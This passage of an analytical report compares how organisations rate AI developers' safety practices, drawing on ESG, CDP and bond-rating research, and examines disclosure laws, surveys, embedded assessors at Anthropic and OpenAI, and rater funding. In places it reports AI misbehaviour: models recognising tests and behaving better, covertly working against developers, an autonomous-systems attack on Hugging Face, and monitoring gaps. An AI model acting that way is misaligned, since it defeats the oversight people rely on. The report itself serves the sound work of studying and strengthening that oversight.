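The choice of rule also affects what a company works on next. If the grade is an average, the company can add points wherever that is easiest. Under a weakest-dimension rule or a gate, Anthropic would gain nothing from improving its governance score and would have to work on risk analysis. But no formula by itself can stop a company from earning a good SaferAI score through written statements alone. A gate can do so only if it requires something the company can't write for itself, such as an outside check.

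### Meta and Google DeepMind

The raters disagree most visibly about Meta and Google DeepMind:

| Rater | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| SaferAI | 21% | 20% |
| AI Lab Watch | 5% | 20% |
| FLI, July 2026 | D+ (1.32) | C (2.01) |

SaferAI attributes the disagreement between raters mainly to scope, since it is the only one that assesses only safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta's framework 41% for risk modelling, the highest score among the twelve frameworks, and found that Google DeepMind's framework relied more than Meta's on phrases like "may be updated if deemed necessary".

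Scope can't fully explain the disagreement, because the Future of Life Institute (FLI) also grades frameworks separately. In its December 2025 edition, FLI gave Google DeepMind's framework a C+ and Meta's a D+, a full letter apart, while SaferAI considered the two almost equal. FLI's reviewers worked from sheets that followed SaferAI's own headings. They probably also read the same versions of the frameworks, since SaferAI rescored companies that updated theirs while it was working. The companies' overall FLI grades that December, a C and a D, were also a full letter apart, so the gap was no smaller when FLI graded only the frameworks.

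By July 2026 scope seemed to matter more. The gap on frameworks had shrunk to about 0.3 points (a C against a C-), while the overall gap was 0.69. Meta's framework grade may have risen because the company had published more detail on how it identifies risks. These comparisons are rough because letter grades don't give exact scores, but they suggest that scope explains between almost none and slightly more than half of the disagreement.

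The rest could come from weights. In SaferAI's scores, Meta leads by one point on identifying risk, six on analysing it and three on governance, while Google DeepMind leads by seven on treating it. A reviewer who gave enough weight to treating risk would therefore put Google DeepMind first without disputing any of SaferAI's scores. Or FLI's reviewers may have read the same passages and rated Google DeepMind's more highly. FLI doesn't publish enough to distinguish these explanations.

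Raters also disagree about how well the whole industry is doing. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at Cambridge, scored companies' policies against 42 practices from a British government list and found that no company met more than 82% of them. SaferAI's highest score, against a more demanding standard, is 34%. Both numbers are right, but each alone would give a reader a very different impression of the industry. When AI Lab Watch launched its new scorecard, a commenter asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% was supposed to mean. Stein-Perlman defended the numbers as much better than nothing, and better than any substitute then available.

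### What the ESG study found

Investors face the same disagreement between ESG raters, and researchers have had enough data to measure its causes. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six major ESG raters, including MSCI, Sustainalytics and S&P Global, on the 924 companies that all six rated in 2014.

The average correlation between two ESG raters was 0.54, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. Pairs ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. The raters agreed most on environmental matters (0.53) and least on governance (0.30). Credit ratings, by comparison, correlate at 0.99. Berg and colleagues attribute this difference partly to the fact that creditworthiness has a fairly clear definition, the probability of default, while people with different values define good ESG performance differently. Financial reporting standards are also much more mature than ESG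 reporting standards. AI safety is closer to ESG than to credit in both respects.

To find out why the raters disagreed, Berg and colleagues went through these steps:

1. They obtained all 709 indicators behind the ratings and sorted them into 64 categories, such as labour practices and lobbying.
2. They averaged each rater's indicators within a category, which gave every company a score per category from each rater.
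3. They used regression to estimate how much weight each rater gave each category. This simple model reproduced the original ratings with 79% to 99% accuracy.
4. They compared the raters in pairs and divided the differences into scope, measurement and weight.

Scope differences arise when only one of two raters covers a subject, and measurement differences arise when both cover it but judge it differently. One ESG rater might assess labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of lawsuits from workers. In AI safety, SaferAI judges a company's protections by reading its framework, while *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, ranks four leading models by how much it would cost an attacker to get past their protections.

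| Source of disagreement | Share among ESG raters | An example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | 56% | SaferAI reads about protections; FAR.AI tries to break them |
| Scope | 38% | FLI considers military use; SaferAI doesn't |
| Weight | 6% | Risk governance is 25% of SaferAI's total, but only about 4% of FLI's if reviewers treat its framework indicators equally |

The shares differ a lot between pairs of raters. Scope accounted for 81% of the disagreement between MSCI and KLD, another of the six, but only 12% of that between Sustainalytics and Refinitiv. The shares also depend on how the researchers sorted the indicators. If they had matched only identical indicators, the raters would have had no indicators in common, and scope would have explained all the disagreement. But the results were similar when the researchers used a different set of categories and when they used data from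 2017.

Weights decide whether Anthropic or OpenAI comes first because only one point separates them, and almost any change can swap them. Weights matter little in ESG ratings, which cover hundreds of companies with a wide spread of scores. Changing the weights there moves most companies only slightly. Two raters who want to agree more would therefore achieve little by adopting the same weights. They would do better to compare how they judged the same evidence, starting with the subjects where their scores differ most.

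Berg and colleagues also found a halo effect. A company that did well with a rater in one category tended to do well with the same rater in the others. After allowing for company and category, this explained 15% of the variation in category scores. They suspect that the way raters organise their work may contribute. An analyst who scores everything about one company may start to see it as good or bad in general. FLI's reviewers, most of whom know the developers well, could have the same problem. A rater can reduce the effect by having one person score a single criterion for every company before moving on to the next criterion. SaferAI assigned governance to a separate researcher, which should at least keep impressions formed there from influencing scores on the other dimensions.

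Raters are unlikely to agree more just because time passes. *ESG Ratings Disagreement and Trading Behaviour* (2025) cites a typical correlation of 0.46 between ESG raters' scores, and research showing that their disagreements have grown.

AI raters may look better by this measure, but there is too little data to tell. The correlation between FLI's July 2026 scores and SaferAI's published percentages is 0.87 across the five companies that both score. With only five companies, that figure is compatible with almost any true level of agreement. The two raters also share evidence, which should make them agree more than independent raters would.

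Berg and colleagues argue that when raters disagree, companies can't tell which improvements will be rewarded, so they may invest less in making them. A single official method would remove this confusion, but Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose one for ESG because they say it would entrench an imperfect measure, make it easier for companies to manipulate, and discourage research into better ones. They also find that ESG ratings contain useful information despite the noise. These points are a good argument for keeping several raters of AI developers, provided each collects some of its own evidence. If they all rely on the same evidence, a mistake in it will affect every rating, and the raters' agreement will make the mistake look more credible.

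### Checking a rater's judgement

A rater can test its consistency by having two people score the same material separately and comparing the results. SaferAI used a weaker check, reviewing scores already given and revising them until few disagreements remained. This catches mistakes and inconsistent scoring across companies. But a reviewer who can see that a colleague gave 50% may settle on 50% too, and the final scores don't show how often the researchers disagreed at first.

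Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among any number of raters. By convention, a value above 0.8 is good, and 0.667 is the minimum for tentative conclusions. Berg and colleagues got 0.55 for the six ESG raters they studied. An organization that rates AI developers could have two people independently score a sample of criteria, then publish the alpha. If it were low for one criterion, the organization would know to rewrite the checklist or drop the criterion.

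Outsiders can't do this for FLI's index because FLI keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential. If five reviewers all give a company a C, its average is 2.0. If two give it an A, one a C and two an F, the average is still 2.0, even though the reviewers disagree sharply. Confidentiality may help reviewers be frank about companies they deal with in their own work, but FLI could still publish the highest and lowest grades in each domain without naming the reviewers.

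Published reasons help in a different way, since they let readers check a judgement without knowing who made it. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence also released its scores as an open spreadsheet, so readers who thought a score was wrong could change it and see the effect on the company's total. SaferAI could easily do the same, and readers would see which rankings depend on a single disputed score.

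Some researchers have thought about how to organise expert grading before anyone grades. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, published by Alaga and colleagues in 2024, sets out seven criteria, such as robustness, and 21 indicators that make them more concrete. Graders give each criterion a letter from A, the gold standard, to F, for substandard. Alaga and colleagues did not grade any companies themselves, but proposed three ways of doing it:

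- In a survey, experts fill in their grades separately. This is cheap and shows how far they disagree, but not why.
- In a Delphi study, experts grade separately, see a summary of the others' grades and reasons, and then have the chance to change their minds. This can clear up disagreements that come from someone missing a passage, although people may also give in to the majority.
- In an audit, an assessor examines a company's framework in depth, ideally with access to internal information. This is the best way to find out whether the commitments work in practice, but it needs the company's cooperation.

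FLI's method is closest to the survey. A Delphi round would suit FLI well because its reviewers already receive the same evidence, and FLI would learn which disagreements remain after discussion.

Stelling and colleagues object that a company can't work out what to do from a criterion as broad as "robustness", so they preferred 65 narrow ones for SaferAI's checklist. They expect a framework that scores well on the checklist to score well on the rubric too, but this may not always be true. A grader using the rubric can mark a framework down for setting its thresholds too high, a flaw that wouldn't lower its checklist score. Narrow criteria make graders more consistent but leave them less room to use what they know. A rater could use both, with a checklist to establish whether a commitment exists and a panel to judge how good it is.

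### Company comment and CDP's mistaken D

Companies know things about themselves that raters don't, so letting them comment before publication is an easy way to catch factual errors. TPI does this, and CDP lets companies appeal afterwards. FLI sends companies a survey before grading, but its account of the grading process doesn't include a chance to respond to a draft grade. Mistral, which came last in July 2026 and hadn't answered the survey, told the news agency AFP that the index's framework didn't suit its approach to developing models, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. With a formal comment stage, Mistral would have had to say which indicators were unsuitable and why, and FLI would have had to answer.

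A technical error can badly distort a grade. A member of the sustainability team at a well-known American company told Trellis that CDP gave the company a D for its 2024 disclosure, after much higher scores in the past. CDP reluctantly agreed not to publish the grade, eventually acknowledged a technical error, and regraded the company A-. CDP told Trellis that its system had marked some "not applicable" answers as unanswered, that this had affected a small number of scores, and that it had issued corrections.

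The mistake was minor, but CDP's gating may have magnified its effect. Answers wrongly marked as missing can keep a company at the disclosure level, however good its other answers are. Under a plain average, the same error would probably have lowered the company's score by a few points. A rater that uses gates should have a person check every failure that lowers a company's grade by more than one level, especially when the company did well the year before.

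Appeals also correct only grades that are too low. This company complained because it knew its D was wrong. If CDP had mistakenly given an A- to a company that deserved a D, that company would have had little reason to report it. A rater has to recheck a random sample of its high grades to find such errors.

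## Getting evidence from companies: public documents, questionnaires and inside access

An AI rater can read what developers publish or must disclose by law, send them questions, or rely on outside assessors who have had inside access to a developer. Inside access reveals more about what a developer does, but it covers fewer companies and gives the developer more control over what is disclosed. Anyone can read the public documents of all nine companies in FLI's index. Five of the nine answered FLI's latest survey, and two, Anthropic and OpenAI, have agreed to bring in outside assessors on terms those companies negotiated themselves.

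### Public documents

TPI accepts no confidential information, and an AI rater would gain a lot by doing the same. It could show readers the passage behind every score and publish without anyone's permission. Developers also couldn't improve their grades by helping the rater in private.

The drawback is that the company writes the documents, and sometimes it doesn't know what they leave out. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers its models from February to July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, highlights a gap in the company's classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous requests. Anthropic took eleven months to notice the gap, and then raised its assessment of the risk that its models could help with known chemical and biological weapons. A rater couldn't have found the gap during that time by reading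 the company's documents, because Anthropic didn't know about it.

Another weakness of published test results is that they mostly describe finished models. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing only the finished model misses a lot. A developer's own staff may use a model long before the public does. Much of the risk depends on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every place where it runs. A model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual. Apollo gives the example of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose so early in development that no test of the final version could have caught it. Apollo had an interest in the conclusion, because it was preparing to become an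 inside evaluator when it wrote this, but the example supports its argument well.

An assessor can tell from public documents whether a developer released its test results on time or dropped a promise, but not whether it switched on the monitoring it describes.

### What the law makes companies disclose

Disclosure laws take away a company's choice about whether to publish at all. They also divide the evidence into a part for the public and a part for officials:

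| Law | What anyone can read | What only officials receive | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Summaries of the framework and of reports on individual models, as far as managing the risk requires | The full framework, a full report on each model, and reports of serious incidents | Signing is voluntary; the European Commission has had the power to enforce the underlying AI Act since August 2026 |
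| California's SB 53 | The framework, and a report with each new model that summarises the company's risk assessment | Summaries of the risks from internal use, and reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | Reports of safety incidents within 72 hours | Signed in December 2025; due to take effect in January 2027 |

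The Future of Life Institute also counts a law in Illinois, SB 315, among those in force or due to take effect.

Under SB 53, a large developer has to explain any material change to its framework within 30 days, which makes it much easier for a rater to keep a log of commitments. In its report on a new model, the developer has to disclose how far outside evaluators took part. If it removes trade secrets or security details, it has to describe what it removed and why. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for these companies, but a rater who has to take a developer's word can put more trust in a statement that would be illegal if false.

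The evidence raters most want goes to government officials. California's Office of Emergency Services receives developers' summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months, along with incident reports. Both are exempt from disclosure under the state's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish an annual summary of incidents, but it won't name the companies, so raters can't use it to grade them. A rater could still ask each developer to publish its own filings with secrets removed. Every large developer already has to prepare the risk summaries, so none could object that preparing them is too much work.

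The law doesn't require every company to disclose the same amount. SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company can also decline to sign the EU's code, as Meta did in July 2025, and show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act. A rater who scores companies on what they publish will therefore sometimes compare a company that had to publish with one that didn't.

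A legal duty to publish does not guarantee a good document either. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. Some of these still lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear account of who decides.

### What FLI's survey asks

A questionnaire lets a rater ask about things that neither law nor custom requires companies to publish. The Future of Life Institute emailed its 35 questions to companies on 20 April 2026 and gave its reviewers the evidence on 3 June, so companies had about six weeks to reply.

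Sixteen of the questions are about whistleblowing policies, six are about outside testing before release, three are about the company's own use of its models, and most of the rest are about its safety practices and teams. The emphasis on whistleblowing makes sense because outsiders often can't read a company's internal rules on how staff may raise concerns, and those rules affect whether anyone hears about a lapse the company would rather keep quiet.

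A survey can add detail about how companies test their models. The Future of Life Institute (2025) asked companies whether they had commissioned outside testing before release and, if so, from whom and for which risks. OpenAI named the American and British AI safety institutes and three private groups, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. It added that testers had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidate. This shows that testing began before the model was finished, but not how independent each tester was.

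In its 2026 survey, FLI tries to fix that by asking each company to describe its relationship with each evaluator, including any financial ties, governance ties or commercial dependence (questions 17 and 18). FLI can then record that a test took place and judge separately how far to trust the tester. For example, reviewers can now see if three of the five evaluators a developer names earn most of their income from it.

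FLI still has to take the answers on trust, but it publishes them in full, which gives some protection against false ones. If a company exaggerates its whistleblower protections, for example, its own employees may notice.

### Who answers and who doesn't

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the index's questionnaire in 2026. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, though xAI had answered it for every earlier edition.

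The five companies that replied took the first five places in the ranking, but this doesn't show how much replying helped them, because companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer questions about it. Replying does give reviewers more to praise, and it earns credit directly because survey engagement is one of the ten indicators for Information Sharing. If reviewers weighted those ten equally, the difference between an A and an F on this one would change a company's overall score by 4 ÷ 10 ÷ 6, or about 0.07 points. That is very little, but it is more than the 0.01 points by which Z.ai finished ahead of Alibaba Cloud.

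FLI has no other way to press companies to respond, whereas CDP can get investors and customers to make the request. A supplier that ignores a letter from a non-profit may be less willing to ignore its biggest customer. Even so, fewer than half of the suppliers that large buyers asked in 2025 can have replied, because those suppliers outnumbered all the companies that answered CDP by about two to one. By that standard, five out of nine is a respectable response rate for a survey with nobody's purchasing power behind it. But FLI covers so few companies that each missing response leaves a large gap in its evidence.

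The number of companies disclosing to CDP fell in 2025, and CDP declined to tell Trellis why. One likely cause is that more than 40 jurisdictions now require emissions disclosure or soon will, and some companies have started to refer investors to their legal filings instead. Trellis cites a University of Zurich study of more than 3,400 companies in 36 countries, which found that the likelihood of disclosing to CDP dropped by 5.5% after disclosure became mandatory. This effect is modest and doesn't show that the new laws explain the whole decline.

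An employee of a technology firm told Trellis that after years of taking part in CDP, she could no longer justify the time, and that investors weren't asking her to take part. A man in the transport industry said his company still submits its data but asks CDP not to score it, because some oil and gas companies had received fairly high scores and he didn't want his company to score lower.

AI raters may face the same drift as disclosure laws take effect. A developer that has just filed a framework in California and a model report in Brussels could reasonably ask why it should also fill in a survey. CDP's answer is that somebody has to collect the data in one place and see that people use it. Maximilian Müller, an accounting researcher at the University of Cologne, told Trellis that the data software extracts from company reports often contains errors, and that CDP's data is still better.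 This argument is weaker for AI, because a few people can read everything that nine developers publish. An AI survey is most useful when it asks about things companies don't have to disclose, as FLI's does with whistleblowing and evaluators' ties to developers.

An AI rater could also copy CDP by having large customers ask developers to complete its survey. Banks, hospitals and governments buy a lot of access to AI models, and any of them could make this request before a developer bids for a contract.

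### The terms for embedded assessors

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator with staff-like access inside a developer. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to taking in such a team, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" there too. Both companies have since announced terms, which differ a good deal:

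| Assessor and developer | What the assessor examines | Limits on what it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models, with employee-like access for six people | Anthropic can't veto reports but can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer and whether safeguards would notice; six people for four months | OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
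| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, over six weeks | Nothing on models that only OpenAI's staff use; OpenAI may ask for other redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including any that its own tests missed | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | The work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

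Anthropic explains the arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It can't publish all the information behind its safety decisions, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors, but it can let outsiders study the material and publish their conclusions. METR's team works in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's French article, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), mentioned the lack of a veto in its headline. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, but its other evaluators get less access than METR and narrower rights to publish.

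OpenAI announced its four assessors a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. One of them, Transluce, gives the most detailed account of the terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. From early December, Transluce's staff will be able to use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI hasn't released, and read the models' raw chains of thought. They will also see selected tests, transcripts from earlier runs and documents in which OpenAI argues that a model is safe. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to agree and also approves the individual staff members.

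Transluce says its access to OpenAI is not "employee-like", and the other assessors' access doesn't seem to be either, as Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, pointed out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and none could read Slack, where staff talk to one another. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx thinks interviews matter because employees can point out things assessors have overlooked. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

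Apollo can also publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to Apollo's announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was down for a weekend. Before reporting the outage, Apollo would have to find the gap in the logs or get OpenAI to confirm it. If it could do neither, it could report only that OpenAI had refused and how the refusal limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also means that a rater shouldn't treat an assessor's silence about a problem as evidence that there was none.

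Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to describe these limits an essential part of the agreement. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined and can state publicly if redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It will also give its full, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one body with some authority over the company will read them.

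Transluce's ban on publishing results about unreleased models is harder to defend. Apollo expects some of the worst risks to appear during internal use, and Transluce will have studied at least one internal model. Under the ban, Transluce won't tell the public what it found, whether the results are alarming or reassuring.

OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. The principles it issued in September, described in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), call for time to fix problems before findings come out. A delay is sensible if the finding is a security hole that someone could exploit, but it can make a report miss a rater's fixed cut-off. A report held back from May to late June this year would have missed FLI's July edition, with the next one about six months later.

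The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible assessors, but thinks the programme falls short of what Altman promised. He thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work. A rater could reasonably treat that part as hired help and leave it out of any score for outside scrutiny.

Anthropic's arrangement has critics too. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. A bank can't dismiss its supervisors. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared centre which hosts some of them. METR takes donations rather than fees, but friendship can also make assessors lenient.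 The objection about authority is stronger, because an assessor who expects to be invited back has a reason to be tactful, and readers can't tell how tactful it has been.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

METR's work on Anthropic's August risk report shows what inside evidence can change. In the public version, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models acting on aims their developer didn't intend, was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) read the internal version for METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their review was fairly light, and they wrote it before the new access began. They saw no other internal material, and Anthropic could veto publication.

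Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, mainly because they thought the models weren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

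So a rater who scored Anthropic's monitoring from the public report would probably have scored it too high, even after reading it carefully. It would also make little sense to award points just because METR agreed with Anthropic. That agreement is good news about the risk in July 2026, but it is mostly due to the models' limits, which Anthropic is working to overcome.

METR published two more pieces on 5 November, after examining more closely how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but they thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This matters because the protections in a safety framework depend on when a model crosses a threshold, and outside reviewers with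 private data were less certain than the company about whether that had happened.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't follow much of the reasoning. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk and to list which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

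The formal terms were a poor guide to how much Anthropic would withhold. It could have blocked the whole October review but removed nothing. It had a right to redact the November assessment, and used it on most of the best evidence. This must be partly because METR had more secrets to reveal the second time. Deeper access seems likely to produce better-founded conclusions that outsiders are less able to check.

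### Using inside findings without seeing the secrets

A rater doesn't need to see a developer's secrets if someone it trusts has seen them and can answer narrow questions. It could send the same short list to every embedded assessor:

- Did the monitoring that the company describes cover all internal use during the period?
- Did the evidence withheld from the public make the company's protections look stronger, weaker or about the same?
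- Did the company refuse any access that you asked for?

The assessor would answer from a fixed set of options, including "couldn't check" and "not allowed to say". None of these answers would reveal how a model works. Jurkovic and colleagues in effect answered the second question in October, and Transluce plans to answer the third. A rater should count "not allowed to say" as no evidence. Otherwise a developer could turn a bad answer into a neutral one by forbidding the assessor to give it.

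The rater also has to judge the redactions, and METR has shown one way to do it. METR (2026) had the unredacted text when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, on the risk of sabotage by its Opus 4.6 model. It assessed what Anthropic had cut, including how much the cuts covered and whether it agreed with the stated reasons. Outsiders who can't see the missing passages can at least learn whether a reader who has seen them thinks the company had good reasons to remove them.

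In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra argues that people are talking about audits and verification before there is much to verify. Nobody has settled how to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. If the evidence stays private, other researchers can't argue about what it means, and the field can't develop standards.

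METR's experience supports Cotra on this point. Much of the redacted evidence in its November assessment had several plausible interpretations, so two competent assessors could have disagreed about the risk. But with the same logs, they should mostly agree on whether a monitoring system covered all internal use. A rater could therefore score facts of this sort from assessors, and report an assessor's overall view of the risk beside the grade, under the assessor's name.

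Comparing companies is harder because METR looks at different things at Anthropic and OpenAI, and Apollo and Transluce ask their own questions. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. Transluce will describe the conditions it works under using AEF-1, a published standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. If other assessors did the same, a rater could at least compare the access each had.

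METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the closest thing so far to a single inside examination of several companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought. METR followed the same process for all four and stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. A rater could base a fair comparison on an exercise like this. But the same four companies have the best grades in FLI's index, and METR did not have this access to the five companies with the lowest grades.

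That creates a problem of fairness. One developer might let in an assessor, who finds that its monitoring covers 80% of internal use, while a second admits nobody and announces that its monitoring is comprehensive. If the rater marks down the first and believes the second, both have a reason to refuse access in future. The rater can avoid this by scoring an unchecked claim no higher than the weakest result that an assessor has confirmed elsewhere. The second developer could then raise its score only by letting an assessor in.

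## Paying for a rater and keeping it independent

Rating companies takes researchers, software and sometimes lawyers, and whoever pays for them may care how the grades turn out. Most raters combine several sources of money, and each source brings its own pressure:

| Who pays | Example | Pressure on the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Rated companies | Credit ratings; CDP's disclosure fees | Keep the companies happy enough to go on paying |
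| Users of the ratings | CDP's data sales | Put results behind a paywall and cover what customers will buy |
| Donors | FLI | Share the donors' priorities, and shrink if they lose interest |
| Investors | TPI | Go easy on companies the investors own, and ignore those they can't buy |
| The public, through taxes or a levy | Government safety institutes | Keep politicians' support, and perhaps protect national champions |

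These pressures can skew ratings even if nobody takes a bribe. A rater that depends on fees could write rules that let most of its customers score fairly well, then apply them equally to every company. Readers would struggle to notice, because no single grade would look odd.

### When bond raters began to charge issuers

The best evidence on the issuer-pays model, in which the rated company pays the rater, comes from bonds. Investors used to pay for bond ratings. Moody's began charging bond issuers in about 1970, but Standard & Poor's (S&P) did not do so for corporate bonds until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses this difference in timing to study the model, comparing the two agencies' ratings of the same 797 corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978.

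When S&P charged investors, its ratings were lower on average than Moody's. After it began charging issuers instead, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. Both agencies were rating the same bonds, so a general improvement in companies' finances can't explain the change. S&P's ratings rose only where the conflict of interest was greatest, on bonds that were likely to bring in larger fees or had weaker credit. S&P could have been too harsh before, or have learned more once issuers were its clients, but better information wouldn't obviously produce that pattern.

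A rater's owners, as well as its customers, can influence its ratings. Simi Kedia, Shivaram Rajgopal and Xing Zhou found in 2014 that Moody's ratings became more favourable to issuers, relative to S&P's, after Moody's became a separate listed company in 2000. Their later paper examined the two shareholders that together owned nearly a quarter of Moody's over the following decade. It found that Moody's was more generous than S&P to companies in which those shareholders had important investments.

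The issuer-pays model, in which rated companies fund the rater, would probably be riskier for AI than for climate, because there are so few developers. CDP's disclosure fees in its 2024–25 financial year averaged about £300 for each of the 24,800 companies that disclosed in 2024. The true average may be several times higher, since CDP's American and European bodies had their own income, but CDP could still lose almost any single company with little effect on its budget. Suppose an AI rater needed £900,000 a year and charged nine developers £100,000 each. The fee would be trivial for most of them, but any one could remove a ninth of the rater's budget by leaving, and those with the worst grades would have the most reason to leave.

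### Taking the choice of auditor away from the company

A levy could use the companies' money without letting them decide who gets it. The strongest test of this idea comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues describe putting 233 of 473 factories under new rules and leaving the rest to choose and pay their own auditors as before.

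Under the new rules, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. A second team rechecked some of the readings, and in the second year auditors earned more for being accurate. Under the old system, auditors had reported suspiciously many readings just below the legal limit, when the true figures were often above it. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a reading that should have failed. The factories also cut their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a favourable report.

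The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the central pool and how much from the rechecks. A rater of AI developers that wanted to use this system should therefore adopt both. The rater would also need a government to collect the money, and companies may resist. After the financial crisis, the US Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission to study a system in which a board would assign agencies to rate complex securities. The commission published its study in 2012 and never set up the board.

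A public rater would face its own pressures. A government that hopes its local developer will become a world leader may not want an official body to give that developer an F. Governments also buy AI models, including for military use.

### Where CDP's money came from

CDP's *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* for the year to March 2025, the latest available, shows an income of £60.5 million:

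| Source | £ million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropic and government grants | 24.1 | 40% |
| Licence and service fees from CDP's American and European bodies | 11.4 | 19% |
| Disclosure fees | 7.4 | 12% |
| Corporate memberships and partnerships | 7.2 | 12% |
| Science Based Targets initiative | 4.0 | 7% |
| Sponsorship and other services | 2.7 | 4% |
| Data partnerships | 2.5 | 4% |
| Investor memberships and signatory fees | 0.7 | 1% |
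| Interest and donated services | 0.4 | 1% |

Rated companies provided at least 12% of CDP's income through disclosure fees. Their total share was probably a good deal higher, because some of the large buyers that pay for memberships are also graded, and the American and European bodies earn commercial income before they pay CDP its licence fees. CDP sends many of its requests on behalf of investors, who paid about a tenth as much as companies paid in disclosure fees.

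CDP was already relying more on rated companies for income before it sold a majority stake. Disclosure fees rose 41% in a year, while grants fell 21%, partly because the previous year's grants had included one-off funding for a new technology platform.

The Science Based Targets initiative created another conflict of interest. Until December 2024, when CDP finished spinning off the initiative as a separate charity, a company could pay one part of CDP to approve its climate targets and get credit for that approval when another part graded it.

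Companies can also choose to pay CDP more than the standard fee. CDP's *How We Are Funded* thanks hundreds of disclosing organisations that "kindly paid the enhanced admin fee" in 2025. They include NVIDIA, Oracle, the oil company Petronas and MSCI, which sells ESG ratings itself. The wealth manager St. James's Place also paid it, and its investment operations director, Marc Berryman, became chair of CDP's finance, audit and risk committee that year. None of this shows that anyone bought a better grade, and CDP's automated scoring would make individual favours difficult. Because CDP names the payers, researchers could check whether they get better grades than similar companies that paid the standard fee.

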